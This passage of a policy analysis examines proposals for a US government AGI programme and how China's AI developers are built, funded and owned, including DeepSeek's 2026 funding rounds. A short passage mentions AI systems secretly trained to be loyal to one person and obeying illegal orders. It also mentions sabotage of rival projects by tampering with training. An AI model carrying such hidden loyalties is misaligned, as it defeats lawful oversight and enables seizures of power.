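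This policy is cheap, and its mistakes are easier to reverse because a team that keeps its own training examples and tests can reuse them on a different base model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted 36 uses of base models across 23 government-backed projects, so several teams already work with more than one. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) makes interoperability one of the three pillars of sovereignty. Without it, a government with five suppliers may be unable to move its work from one to another.

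Buying from several suppliers protects a state less than it appears to if they all answer to the same government. In June 2026 the US government restricted OpenAI's newest model as well as Anthropic's. To diversify, a state would need suppliers from more than one country, and it has few options. Mistral is the main open-weight developer outside the United States and China, yet after February 2025 no new project in the index that year used its models as a base. Chinese open models are more widely used, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The new dependency is milder in one respect, because the Chinese government cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

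The next versions of these models may not be open. Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen, as Meta has with its newer models. If open base models become scarce, countries that only adapt existing models will have to work with ageing ones. Projects that train models from scratch would then be useful to other countries too, because most of them release weights that others can adapt. This is the best remaining argument for paying to train a base model, but it doesn't require every country to train one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Several governments could split the cost of training a shared model, provided they could agree on whose languages and needs came first.

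Winter-Levy favours another kind of insurance, which is to control a part of the AI supply chain that the United States needs. This leverage would be useful in almost every future the article considers, and most useful in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. Taiwan has such leverage through chip manufacturing, but only because it began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

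## The case for a programme run by defence and security agencies

The military case for state-funded models comes from the United States, which leads in frontier AI, while the civilian case comes mostly from countries that cannot reach the frontier. Supporters of the military case think AI will soon matter so much in war that the US government should not leave its development to companies, even American ones.

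Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that at least matches humans at every kind of thinking. All 12 commissioners approved the report, including Jacob Helberg, who later called digital sovereignty a trap.

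*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, later addressed how to set up and secure such a programme. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not itself take over any company.

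### From military value to state control

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military value. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The rest of his argument depends heavily on this forecast. Today, having the latest model matters more for some military uses than for others. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years in technical work at a leading developer, notes that armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one. The exceptions are fields such as cyberwarfare, where small advantages add up quickly.

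Another argument for a state programme is the risk of theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have been preparing for China's Ministry of State Security. *America's Superintelligence Project* went further, saying that all the leading American developers had "almost certainly" been penetrated already, a claim outsiders cannot check. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most developers at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Level 5, the standard needed against the most capable states, could take five years of research to reach. That estimate supports the case for government help, but it also means that a state programme that began in 2027, as on Aschenbrenner's timetable, might not have level 5 security when it built its most dangerous models.

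Supporters also want AI to be under lawful command. Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should control such a weapon alone, any more than Elon Musk should command the nuclear arsenal. He says that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". But nuclear command is an odd model for limiting one person's power. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Moving AI from a company to the state would make the decision-maker answerable to voters, but would not necessarily involve more people in the decision.

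The last step in the argument is that a vendor should not set the terms on which the state uses AI. This issue became acute in February 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government can escape vendors' terms by holding a model's weights. This justifies holding a copy of a model, but it is a poor reason for the state to run a laboratory. By Grogan's account, the leading open reasoning models are mostly Chinese, so the Pentagon would have to accept one of those, settle for a weaker American model or negotiate for the weights of a closed one. Its AI strategy of January 2026 relies on competition instead. According to Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), the Pentagon wants systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity".

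### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison is weakest on talent. In 1942 the physicists who understood nuclear fission worked mostly at universities, and no company was hiring them to build bombs, whereas the best AI researchers already work for companies that are building what the government would want. jhallard thinks a handful of people can make the difference between a leading developer and a middling one. Many of them are rich enough to quit, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move to a rival. When jhallard wrote in 2026, Meta had spent heavily on hiring from its competitors but had not caught up with them.

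Security vetting would shrink the pool further, since many top researchers are Chinese nationals. The Manhattan Project overcame a similar problem. Enrico Fermi was officially an enemy alien for much of 1942, while he was working on the first reactor. OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a non-profit, when it could offer little financial reward. A state programme might also recruit without high pay in a real emergency, but it would be harder in peacetime.

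Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in 2025 that the AGI project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan Project had. The comparison is only partly right, because companies such as DuPont built and ran the bomb plants but the government owned them. In AI, the companies also own most of the data centres. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about four times that in capital investments in 2025, though not all of it went on AI. A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore be smaller than the industry it was supposed to lead, unless it took over the industry's machines.

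Unlike the atomic bomb, AI has many civilian customers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion by May 2026. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, steel and explosives, which armies need and governments simply buy. Aschenbrenner prefers the example of Boeing, which built the B-29 and later bombers for the military, then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. He expects civilian AI to flourish in the same way once the danger has passed. But with AI, the civilian business came first. Its sales help pay for each new model, and its users supply feedback that improves the next one. A programme that shut out civilian customers would lose both. Boeing was also a private company throughout, which makes it a better precedent for contracting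 than for nationalisation.

Secrecy would also be harder to maintain. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts that Los Alamos did not appear on maps and that families arrived by train under code names. Yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, still passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A government can keep a model's weights in a few guarded places, but RAND, an American research organisation, finds the techniques behind the models far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Tight security also slows the work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers having to wait for permission to run experiments or use particular tools, and being barred from some experiments altogether.

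Aschenbrenner does not expect the government to act quickly or gracefully. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. Fermi waited months for research funding and at first received only $6,000, and American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that the programme would follow by 2028. So far the administration has chosen a voluntary accord with the companies, which falls far short of moving several hundred researchers to a secure site, but the forecast still has more than a year to run.

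### How China might respond

Even a well-run programme could make the United States less safe if it frightened its rivals. This is the main objection in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* supports US adoption of AI-enabled weapons but rejects a "Manhattan Project" aimed at a monopoly on superintelligence. China would have reason to sabotage such a project, because it would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the AI.

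The sabotage could begin with spying. Insiders or hackers might then tamper with training so that the model performed poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants could follow, and in the extreme case a state could launch missile strikes on data centres. Burying the data centres would offer some protection, but construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the standoff could be stable, but that a bid for monopoly would upset it.

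One could reply that Chinese leaders would have the same reason to fear superintelligence built by OpenAI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a state can expect sabotage of any AI project that a rival considers an unacceptable risk, and they say several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. Their objection therefore applies to a race for dominance, whoever runs it. Government control still makes matters worse, because it removes any doubt that the state is behind the effort and may gather the best people and machines at one site.

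Aschenbrenner proposes to reassure other countries by sharing the peaceful benefits of AI with those that give up their own superintelligence projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. The partnership would be less secure than a national programme but more secure than a corporate one, and including several decision-makers would make misuse less likely. This might reassure France or Japan, but it is harder to see why China would find an American-led alliance less threatening than a programme run by the United States alone.

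Predicting a race also risks helping to start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's supposedly neutral description makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The charge has some force, since *America's Superintelligence Project* credits his essays with bringing the idea of a government programme into the mainstream.

### Concentrating power at home

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the effects of merging the Western developers into one project. It finds the effects on security and on the race with China unclear. A single project could have better defences, but it would attract more determined thieves. Pooling the West's computers might lengthen the American lead, or it might prompt China to pool its own. The effect on the concentration of power is clearer. Fewer outsiders would have the skill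 and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the public would probably get less access to advanced AI because no competitor would be trying to sell it. The project would also be closer to the government, so a small group trying to seize power would have fewer independent centres of power to overcome.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but says it could be wrong for several reasons. For example, it might be possible to secure only a single project, or regulation might fail to stop private developers from cutting corners on safety to win.

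Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but law and custom restrain it, and nobody thinks the solution is to give private companies their own nuclear weapons. He adds that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. These are fair points against trusting companies, but they are less reassuring about a merged project, which would combine the developers' technical power with the state's legal and military power. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system may obey one, particularly if someone has secretly trained it to be loyal to them.

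A better reply is that a single project need not sell everything itself or keep everything secret. Private companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress could limit the project's powers. Aschenbrenner would require Senate confirmation for its senior officials, since in the 1940s Congress and even the vice-president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. Forethought considers such safeguards useful but weaker than competition, because the government could change its own rules.

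### Between a contract and nationalisation

The main proposals differ in what they leave in private hands, but few would make AI researchers government employees. Aschenbrenner thinks the relationship could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government. The commission's milder plan would let the government sign multi-year contracts and give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders at the front of a supplier's queue.

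| Form | What the state gains | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Models or research on agreed terms | Ownership, staff and other customers |
| Embedded security staff | Vetting, monitoring and guarded sites | Ownership and most business decisions |
| Equity stake | Dividends and perhaps votes | Daily management |
| Public-private consortium | Joint direction of pooled staff and compute | Part of the ownership and later civilian sales |
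| Legal compulsion | Priority access to products or compute | Formal ownership |
| Full nationalisation | Ownership and command | Nothing |

The arguments for a military programme support different options in this table. Weak security is a reason to put government specialists inside companies, at least if they can protect several developers at once. Disputes over terms of use are a reason to write better contracts or obtain a copy of the weights. Only the belief that the United States must pool its researchers and chips to win a race supports a consortium or anything beyond it.

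A government can own shares in AI companies and collect dividends without directing military research. The US government already holds stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited by Lichtenberg, and President Trump has said it might add AI developers. Nationalisation does not have to serve the armed forces either. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the public to expropriate AI companies partly because they are "embedding" themselves in the security state (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026), and a defence-run programme would complete the merger he fears.

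Legal compulsion could give a government nearly as much control over AI companies as nationalisation would. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the supply of essential materials and services. If the government claimed enough of the country's compute, nobody else could train a frontier model. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that officials will add such powers one at a time as security worries grow, and will take over companies outright only as a last resort.

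jhallard's essay follows that path to a bad end. The government first demands access to an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within months. It then forces the developer to remove safeguards from a newer one. A few senior researchers resign, others slow down, and investors begin to worry about political risk. The government has to guarantee the company's debts, asks for board seats in return, and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier. The story is invented, and it depends on rival companies being free to hire the people who leave. A government that took over every leading American developer at once would close off that escape, but some of the researchers could still go abroad.

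## Who builds China's AI models

China's best-known AI models come from companies, not from a government programme like the AI "Manhattan Project" that some Americans want in order to stay ahead of China. There is good evidence about who builds the models, but much weaker evidence about how independent those companies are of the state and who decides what they build.

### What the registry shows

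Since 2023, developers in China have had to file public-facing generative AI models with regulators before launch. Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, updated to November 2025, in *China's AI Landscape*.

They come from two datasets. The first lists generative AI services. It covers organisations that develop a model, by training it from scratch or fine-tuning an open one, and organisations that deploy someone else's model unchanged. The second lists "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Qian used the first to see who was building and deploying models, and the second to see what the leading developers were making.

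Private companies have led development and deployment since 2023. They include Alibaba, the education company TAL and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State-owned enterprises, universities, public research institutes, government bodies and state media have become more active but still play a smaller role.

In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the consultancy Trivium China counted 3,739 generative tools across both datasets in April 2025 and found that organisations with identified ties to the state had registered about 22 percent of them. It defines ties broadly, so a company can qualify because a state innovation fund owns a small minority of its shares. However, Trivium counts Huawei and ByteDance as private and expects many people to disagree.

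Among state-owned enterprises, Qian counted seven models from Inspur, an information-technology group, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Trivium's totals for the same companies are 28, 38 and 41 because it also counts the deep-synthesis algorithms. These totals are a poor guide to ability, since DeepSeek had only three entries while Alibaba had 66.

Most state bodies build models for a particular field. Tongji University's civil engineers made CivilGPT, and a government information centre in Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, made a model for legal cooperation with South-East Asia. Many large state companies need outside help. The oil company PetroChina built its 70-billion-parameter Kunlun model with China Mobile, Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. When DeepSeek's model came out, the electricity company State Grid announced that it would use DeepSeek's model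 to improve its own. Trivium found that China Mobile was the only central state-owned enterprise that appeared to be doing truly original work on models.

Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for over 80 percent of the activity Qian measured, and the top three for over 60 percent. These regions have strong economies and many engineers. Their local governments also often pay companies to file models, so some of the concentration may reflect where these payments are highest.

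The state plays a larger part in poorer regions. In Inner Mongolia, state-owned or state-funded enterprises had registered three of the five tools Trivium found, and in Jilin, state-affiliated bodies had registered four of seven. Trivium suggests that in these places, only organisations close to the government have both the money for such projects and a reason to attempt them without an obvious market. Private leadership therefore seems to depend on conditions that much of China lacks, though the numbers are tiny.

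### What the registry misses

One entry in the register covers a whole model family. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share an entry, and later versions usually aren't recorded. The latest official figures support this. In September and October 2026, regulators accepted 133 new services but recorded a change to only one existing filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). By the end of October the register held 1,245 services, plus 955 applications that directly use a model already filed.

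The registry exists to protect public order online, so it leaves out companies' internal tools, military research and services offered only abroad. Leaving out military research makes the state's part look smaller than it is. The missing updates make it look larger, because private frontier developers release new versions most often. Qian also warns that filings appear two to five months after developers apply and that the datasets contain some errors.

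More seriously, the registry gives a bank's chatbot the same weight as a frontier model. Rankings of the strongest models are better evidence of who leads. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Twenty-two Chinese open-weight models ranked above the best American one on 4 December 2025. All of them came from five companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meituan, best known for food delivery. None came from a state laboratory or a state-owned enterprise. Developers can game such rankings, and this one is a year old, but neither limitation easily explains the pattern. Moonshot's more recent Kimi K3 also fits it.

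### Start-ups, platforms and laboratories

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) examined five leading independent developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. None of them began as a state-owned company.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a model developer with private origins. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he already owned. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention. State investors later supplied about 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 percent in the first, according to figures from The Information cited by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026).

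The other start-ups began more conventionally. Yang Zhilin, who had been at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Yan Junjie co-founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, came from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing.

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is harder to classify. It grew out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department in 2019 and has since listed its shares in Hong Kong. Calling it private is accurate today, but leaves out that its work began at a public university.

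The filings of the large platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu) reflect their existing businesses. Alibaba concentrates on shopping and Tencent on entertainment, and all four offer "virtual humans", which can host online sales broadcasts. Qian found that most leading developers were working on products like these. DeepSeek and Moonshot were exceptions, concentrating on general-purpose text models.

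State laboratories make up the rest. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds general-purpose models, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had registered at least 30 tools by April 2025. Pengcheng National Laboratory has a model with 200 billion parameters. Trivium considers these laboratories far more innovative than the state-owned enterprises.

Some laboratories are hard to classify as public or private. WireScreen classifies the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as a state laboratory, whereas Meinhardt and colleagues list it as non-profit or university-based. Zhejiang Lab is a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Classifying such laboratories differently would slightly change the totals of private and state developers, but not who makes the top models.

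### National plans

People who see Chinese AI as state-directed argue that the state sets the goals and creates the conditions for private firms to build the models. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes a detailed case that the central government announces priorities and provinces compete to carry them out, because local officials win promotion through visible results.

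The plans go back more than a decade:

- **2015:** the "Internet+" plan is the first national policy document to mention AI.
- **2017:** the New Generation AI Development Plan aims to make China a global leader in AI by 2030.
- **2021:** the Fourteenth Five-Year Plan lists AI among the country's frontier industries.
- **August 2025:** the "AI Plus" plan sets targets for using AI across the economy and in government.
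- **March 2026:** the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as its predecessor.

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, credits the 2017 plan with mobilising ministries, local governments, research institutes and companies. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The plan came out only in July 2017, so it cannot explain all of that rise. Chinese companies later dominated the world market for facial recognition, which their government was buying for surveillance.

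The plan was less successful with language models. ChatGPT's release, five years after the plan was published, showed that China had fallen behind, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened at home. DeepSeek, one of the companies that later helped China catch up, had received little attention from the state. This suggests that states can use a national plan to expand an industry around a known technology more easily than to choose the next technology.

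Specialists also disagree about what the plans are for. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Jamestown (2025), a Washington research group, argues that Beijing and some provinces began promoting general intelligence in 2020 and that the AI Plus plan turned it into national targets. It says a "new national system" unites state institutions, elite laboratories and firms behind that goal. According to American Affairs, the central government has not yet settled on one approach and is supporting several.

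The best-known targets fit Chan's view better. AI Plus calls for AI to reach 70 percent integration in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These goals are for users of AI, so developers can still decide what kind of model to build. But the goals also make it hard to tell a company's motives from the state's, because a company like Alibaba serves both its shareholders and the national plan when it adds AI to its shopping and food-delivery services.

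The timing of new models gives limited and mixed evidence about whether companies or the state drive their development. New model filings rose about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and new deployments rose after about three months. Given how long reviews take, Qian considers this consistent with companies rushing to answer a competitor or to profit from its model. But Qian also thinks the state may have coordinated a wave of new developers in mid-2023.

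### Where the researchers trained

The state's most lasting contribution may be trained researchers. Meinhardt and colleagues call China's researchers, who are increasingly educated in the country, the bedrock of its open-weight models. They credit education policy and public research funding with producing these researchers.

Although privately funded, DeepSeek drew on this supply of researchers. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, identified 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145, or 53.5 percent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. This is strong evidence of domestic training, but affiliations don't show who paid for that training, and some of the institutions may be companies.

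Foreign laboratories also trained people. Eighty of DeepSeek's authors had an American affiliation at some point, and they were the most cited group. According to WireScreen, 16 of 52 leading industry figures profiled by The Wire China had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its Beijing laboratory. Educating researchers makes private development possible, but it does not give a state control over what they do. The American government, for example, paid for much early computing research but did not direct Google.

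### More state money for chips than for models

The Chinese state gives its heaviest support to chips and much less direct help to AI models and applications, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

| Layer | Main builders | The state's role |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Huawei, the manufacturer SMIC and smaller designers | Large national and local investment funds |
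| Software frameworks (toolkits for building models) | Baidu and Huawei | Leaves development to large companies and promotes domestic products |
| Models | Start-ups, platforms and laboratories | A protected market, support for open source and some help with computing costs |
| Applications | Companies in many industries, including state-owned ones | Targets for adoption, and use in public services |

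The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has had three rounds since 2014, worth 139 billion, 204 billion and 340 billion yuan, or about $93 billion in total. China's national AI fund, launched in January 2025, started with 60 billion yuan, less than a tenth of that total. The comparison leaves out local funds and bank lending, but it gives a fair idea of priorities. Chan describes the chip effort, but not the work on models, as "Manhattan Project-like".

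The money has had mixed results. It helped make SMIC the only Chinese company able to produce advanced 7-nanometre chips, but Tsinghua Unigroup, another chipmaker the fund had backed, collapsed. Despite state encouragement of domestic frameworks, Chinese developers still prefer PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are American in origin and free to use.

The Chinese state may have spent little on models because their developers needed less help than chipmakers, rather than because it chose to stay out. Chip factories are very expensive, and American export controls threaten China's supply of foreign chips. Model developers had plenty of private funding and could learn from open models such as Meta's Llama. China's ban on leading Western models also protected them from competition at home, which was worth a great deal and cost the state budget almost nothing.

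The state can also have influence without spending money. According to RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, the party-state began to shift from direct spending towards mandates after local budgets tightened around 2021 and 2022. In AI, the authorities mobilise state laboratories and assign tasks to leading firms, according to a MERICS study. For instance, the state-backed Pengcheng laboratory brings organisations together to pool scarce computing power for training models. A privately funded developer can therefore work on a project that officials arranged.

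The interests of developers and the state diverge most clearly over chips. Xi Jinping has called for an "independent and controllable" AI industry, yet in 2025 DeepSeek considered Huawei's most advanced chip inadequate for training, MERICS reports. Developers may find it harder to reject domestic chips on commercial grounds in future. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent by 2025, according to Chan, and Huawei accounted for about half of their sales. As export controls push them towards domestic chips, private developers will depend more on the part of the industry that the state has done most to build.

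## Who pays for and owns China's AI developers

At least four of China's five leading independent developers now have state investors. How much independence they have lost depends on what those investors got in return. At DeepSeek, almost all of them have a claim on future profits but no votes. The state also supports developers without buying shares.

### How public money reaches private developers

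The Chinese state invests through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds (Chen, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, 2026). The national AI fund can buy a developer's shares directly. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and insurers such as China Life also invest. The large state banks hold small indirect stakes in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, according to the Securities Times' *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* (2026).

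Governments invest indirectly through guidance funds. A government provides the first part of the money, other investors add theirs, and a manager chooses the companies. Some guidance funds invest in other funds, which then choose the companies. A local government may insist that part of the money stay in its area, but it has less say over which companies receive the money with each extra layer of funds.

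Local governments also support developers without becoming shareholders. Some pay a reward when regulators accept a model filing, and some issue compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting chips. Such support can reach 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, and 50 million yuan in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Hangzhou's maximum is only a thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in June 2026. It could help a start-up adapt an open model, but it would not pay for a frontier model. A weakness of filing rewards is that a company can collect one for a model that hardly anyone uses.

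The state has a much larger role in investment funds. Chen reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The figure covers the whole private-equity market and doesn't measure how much of China's AI industry the state owns. It counts money that investors have promised, some of which may not have reached any company yet, and doesn't account for the shares that founders keep. Because foreign and private Chinese investors have been pulling back, the state's share could also have risen without any increase in state spending.

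The figure suggests that a Chinese start-up will find it hard to raise money from funds without taking some from the state. A state body's indirect stake in a company is therefore weak evidence that officials chose the company.

### Tracing the owners of five developers

WireScreen used share registers to trace the five developers' ultimate owners on 6 August 2026. The table shows its results, which predate DeepSeek's second funding round.

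| Developer | Founders' position | State holding | Stock listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28% | Reportedly preparing for Shanghai |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1% | Reportedly restructuring for Hong Kong |
| StepFun | 99%, on a register that predates an April 2026 restructuring | State investors, percentages not yet available | Reportedly preparing for Hong Kong |
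| MiniMax | Yan Junjie holds 22.7% of shares but controls the company | None given | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 |

Moonshot has the largest measured state holding, all of it indirect. Its register lists thirteen direct shareholders, including Yang, Tencent and several investment partnerships, but no government body. WireScreen traced the partnerships' investors and found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot. The national pension fund holds 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 percent and the city of Yangzhou 1 percent. A district asset office has the smallest holding, at 0.1 percent.

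To calculate a look-through stake, one multiplies the percentages along the chain of ownership. DeepSeek's June round gives a simple example. A fund of the Zhejiang provincial government holds 6.8966 percent of a fund run by the investment firm Monolith, according to Ye (2026), in *DeepSeek Valued at Over 320 Billion Yuan*. Monolith's fund held 9.70 percent of a partnership that in turn held 8.52 percent of DeepSeek. The Zhejiang fund's stake was therefore

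0.068966 × 0.0970 × 0.0852 ≈ 0.00057, or 0.057 percent.

Ye identifies four more state-backed investors in Monolith's fund. Together the five hold 21 percent of the fund, which came to about 0.17 percent of DeepSeek if all their money counts as the state's. WireScreen's 0.28 percent covers only the national AI fund, so the state's full interest in DeepSeek that summer was at least 50 percent larger, though still tiny.

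The 18.1 percent figure for Moonshot needs more caution because it describes only the Beijing operating company. Foreign venture investors usually buy shares in a parent company registered abroad, whose shareholder register is private, so the state's share of the whole group could be quite different. WireScreen also recorded 4.5 percent for state enterprises and 3.6 percent for guidance funds but didn't add them to the total. Another 1.8 percent belongs to state-linked insurers.

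The eighteen bodies also may not want the same thing. The pension fund, which holds two-fifths of their combined stake, has to pay pensions and presumably cares most about returns. Shenzhen may care more about jobs and tax revenue. They all answer to the same party-state, which could in principle tell them to act together, but they invest through funds and so have no direct vote at Moonshot.

The developers' other large investors are often competitors. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, and both build their own models. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent. A developer that wants to avoid state money may therefore have to depend on a rival platform.

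### DeepSeek's first round, June 2026

DeepSeek avoided both kinds of dependence for almost three years by relying on Liang's hedge fund. In April 2026 it began raising money from outsiders, partly to pay for more compute. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Some had speculated that the Big Fund, the state's chip fund, would lead the round instead.

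The round totaled about 51 billion yuan, or roughly $7.5 billion. *Has DeepSeek's Real Valuation Surfaced?* (Liu, 2026) lists the other reported contributions: 10 billion yuan from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and about 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital. Two smaller investment firms put in 1.5 billion each. The national AI fund's 980 million was the smallest contribution listed.

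The commercial investors accepted unusual terms. They bought into a partnership managed by a company that Liang controls, which gave them an economic interest but no votes. They had to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner, and could not expect board seats. The AI fund was the only exception, according to insiders' accounts in JRJ's *The Largest Single Funding Round in China's AI Industry* (2026). It invested in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up.

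A stock-exchange filing makes it possible to check the size of the fund's stake. The luggage maker Korrun, which had put money into Monolith's fund, disclosed that the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, as the Securities Times' *300577 Takes an Indirect Stake* (2026) reports. Dividing the first figure by the second values DeepSeek at 350.9 billion yuan after the round. The AI fund's stake was then

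0.98 ÷ 350.9 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 percent,

which matches the company register. Some reports give the fund's payment as 1 billion yuan, which would make 0.285 percent. The valuation thus rests on a filing, while the fund's payment comes from press reports. Another listed investor, By-Health, disclosed paying 130 million yuan for 0.04 percent, which implies a valuation of 325 billion. The gap is probably due to rounding, because anything from 0.035 to 0.045 percent rounds to 0.04.

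The shares issued in June made up 8.8 percent of DeepSeek and were worth about 31 billion yuan at this valuation, roughly what the outsiders paid. Liang's 20 billion yuan therefore seems to have bought no new shares, which makes it doubtful that he kept control by leading the round. The partnership and its terms protected his control.

### The second round, October 2026

Four months later DeepSeek raised twice as much, 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). It had first sought 50 billion yuan, then doubled its target. The round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Insiders linked the larger target to rising prices for Nvidia's advanced chips and to fears of an AI bubble.

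State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money DeepSeek raised, up from 2 percent in June. East Money's *Details of DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Revealed* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, names China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, as investors of 2 to 8 billion yuan each. The AI fund added another 1 billion yuan.

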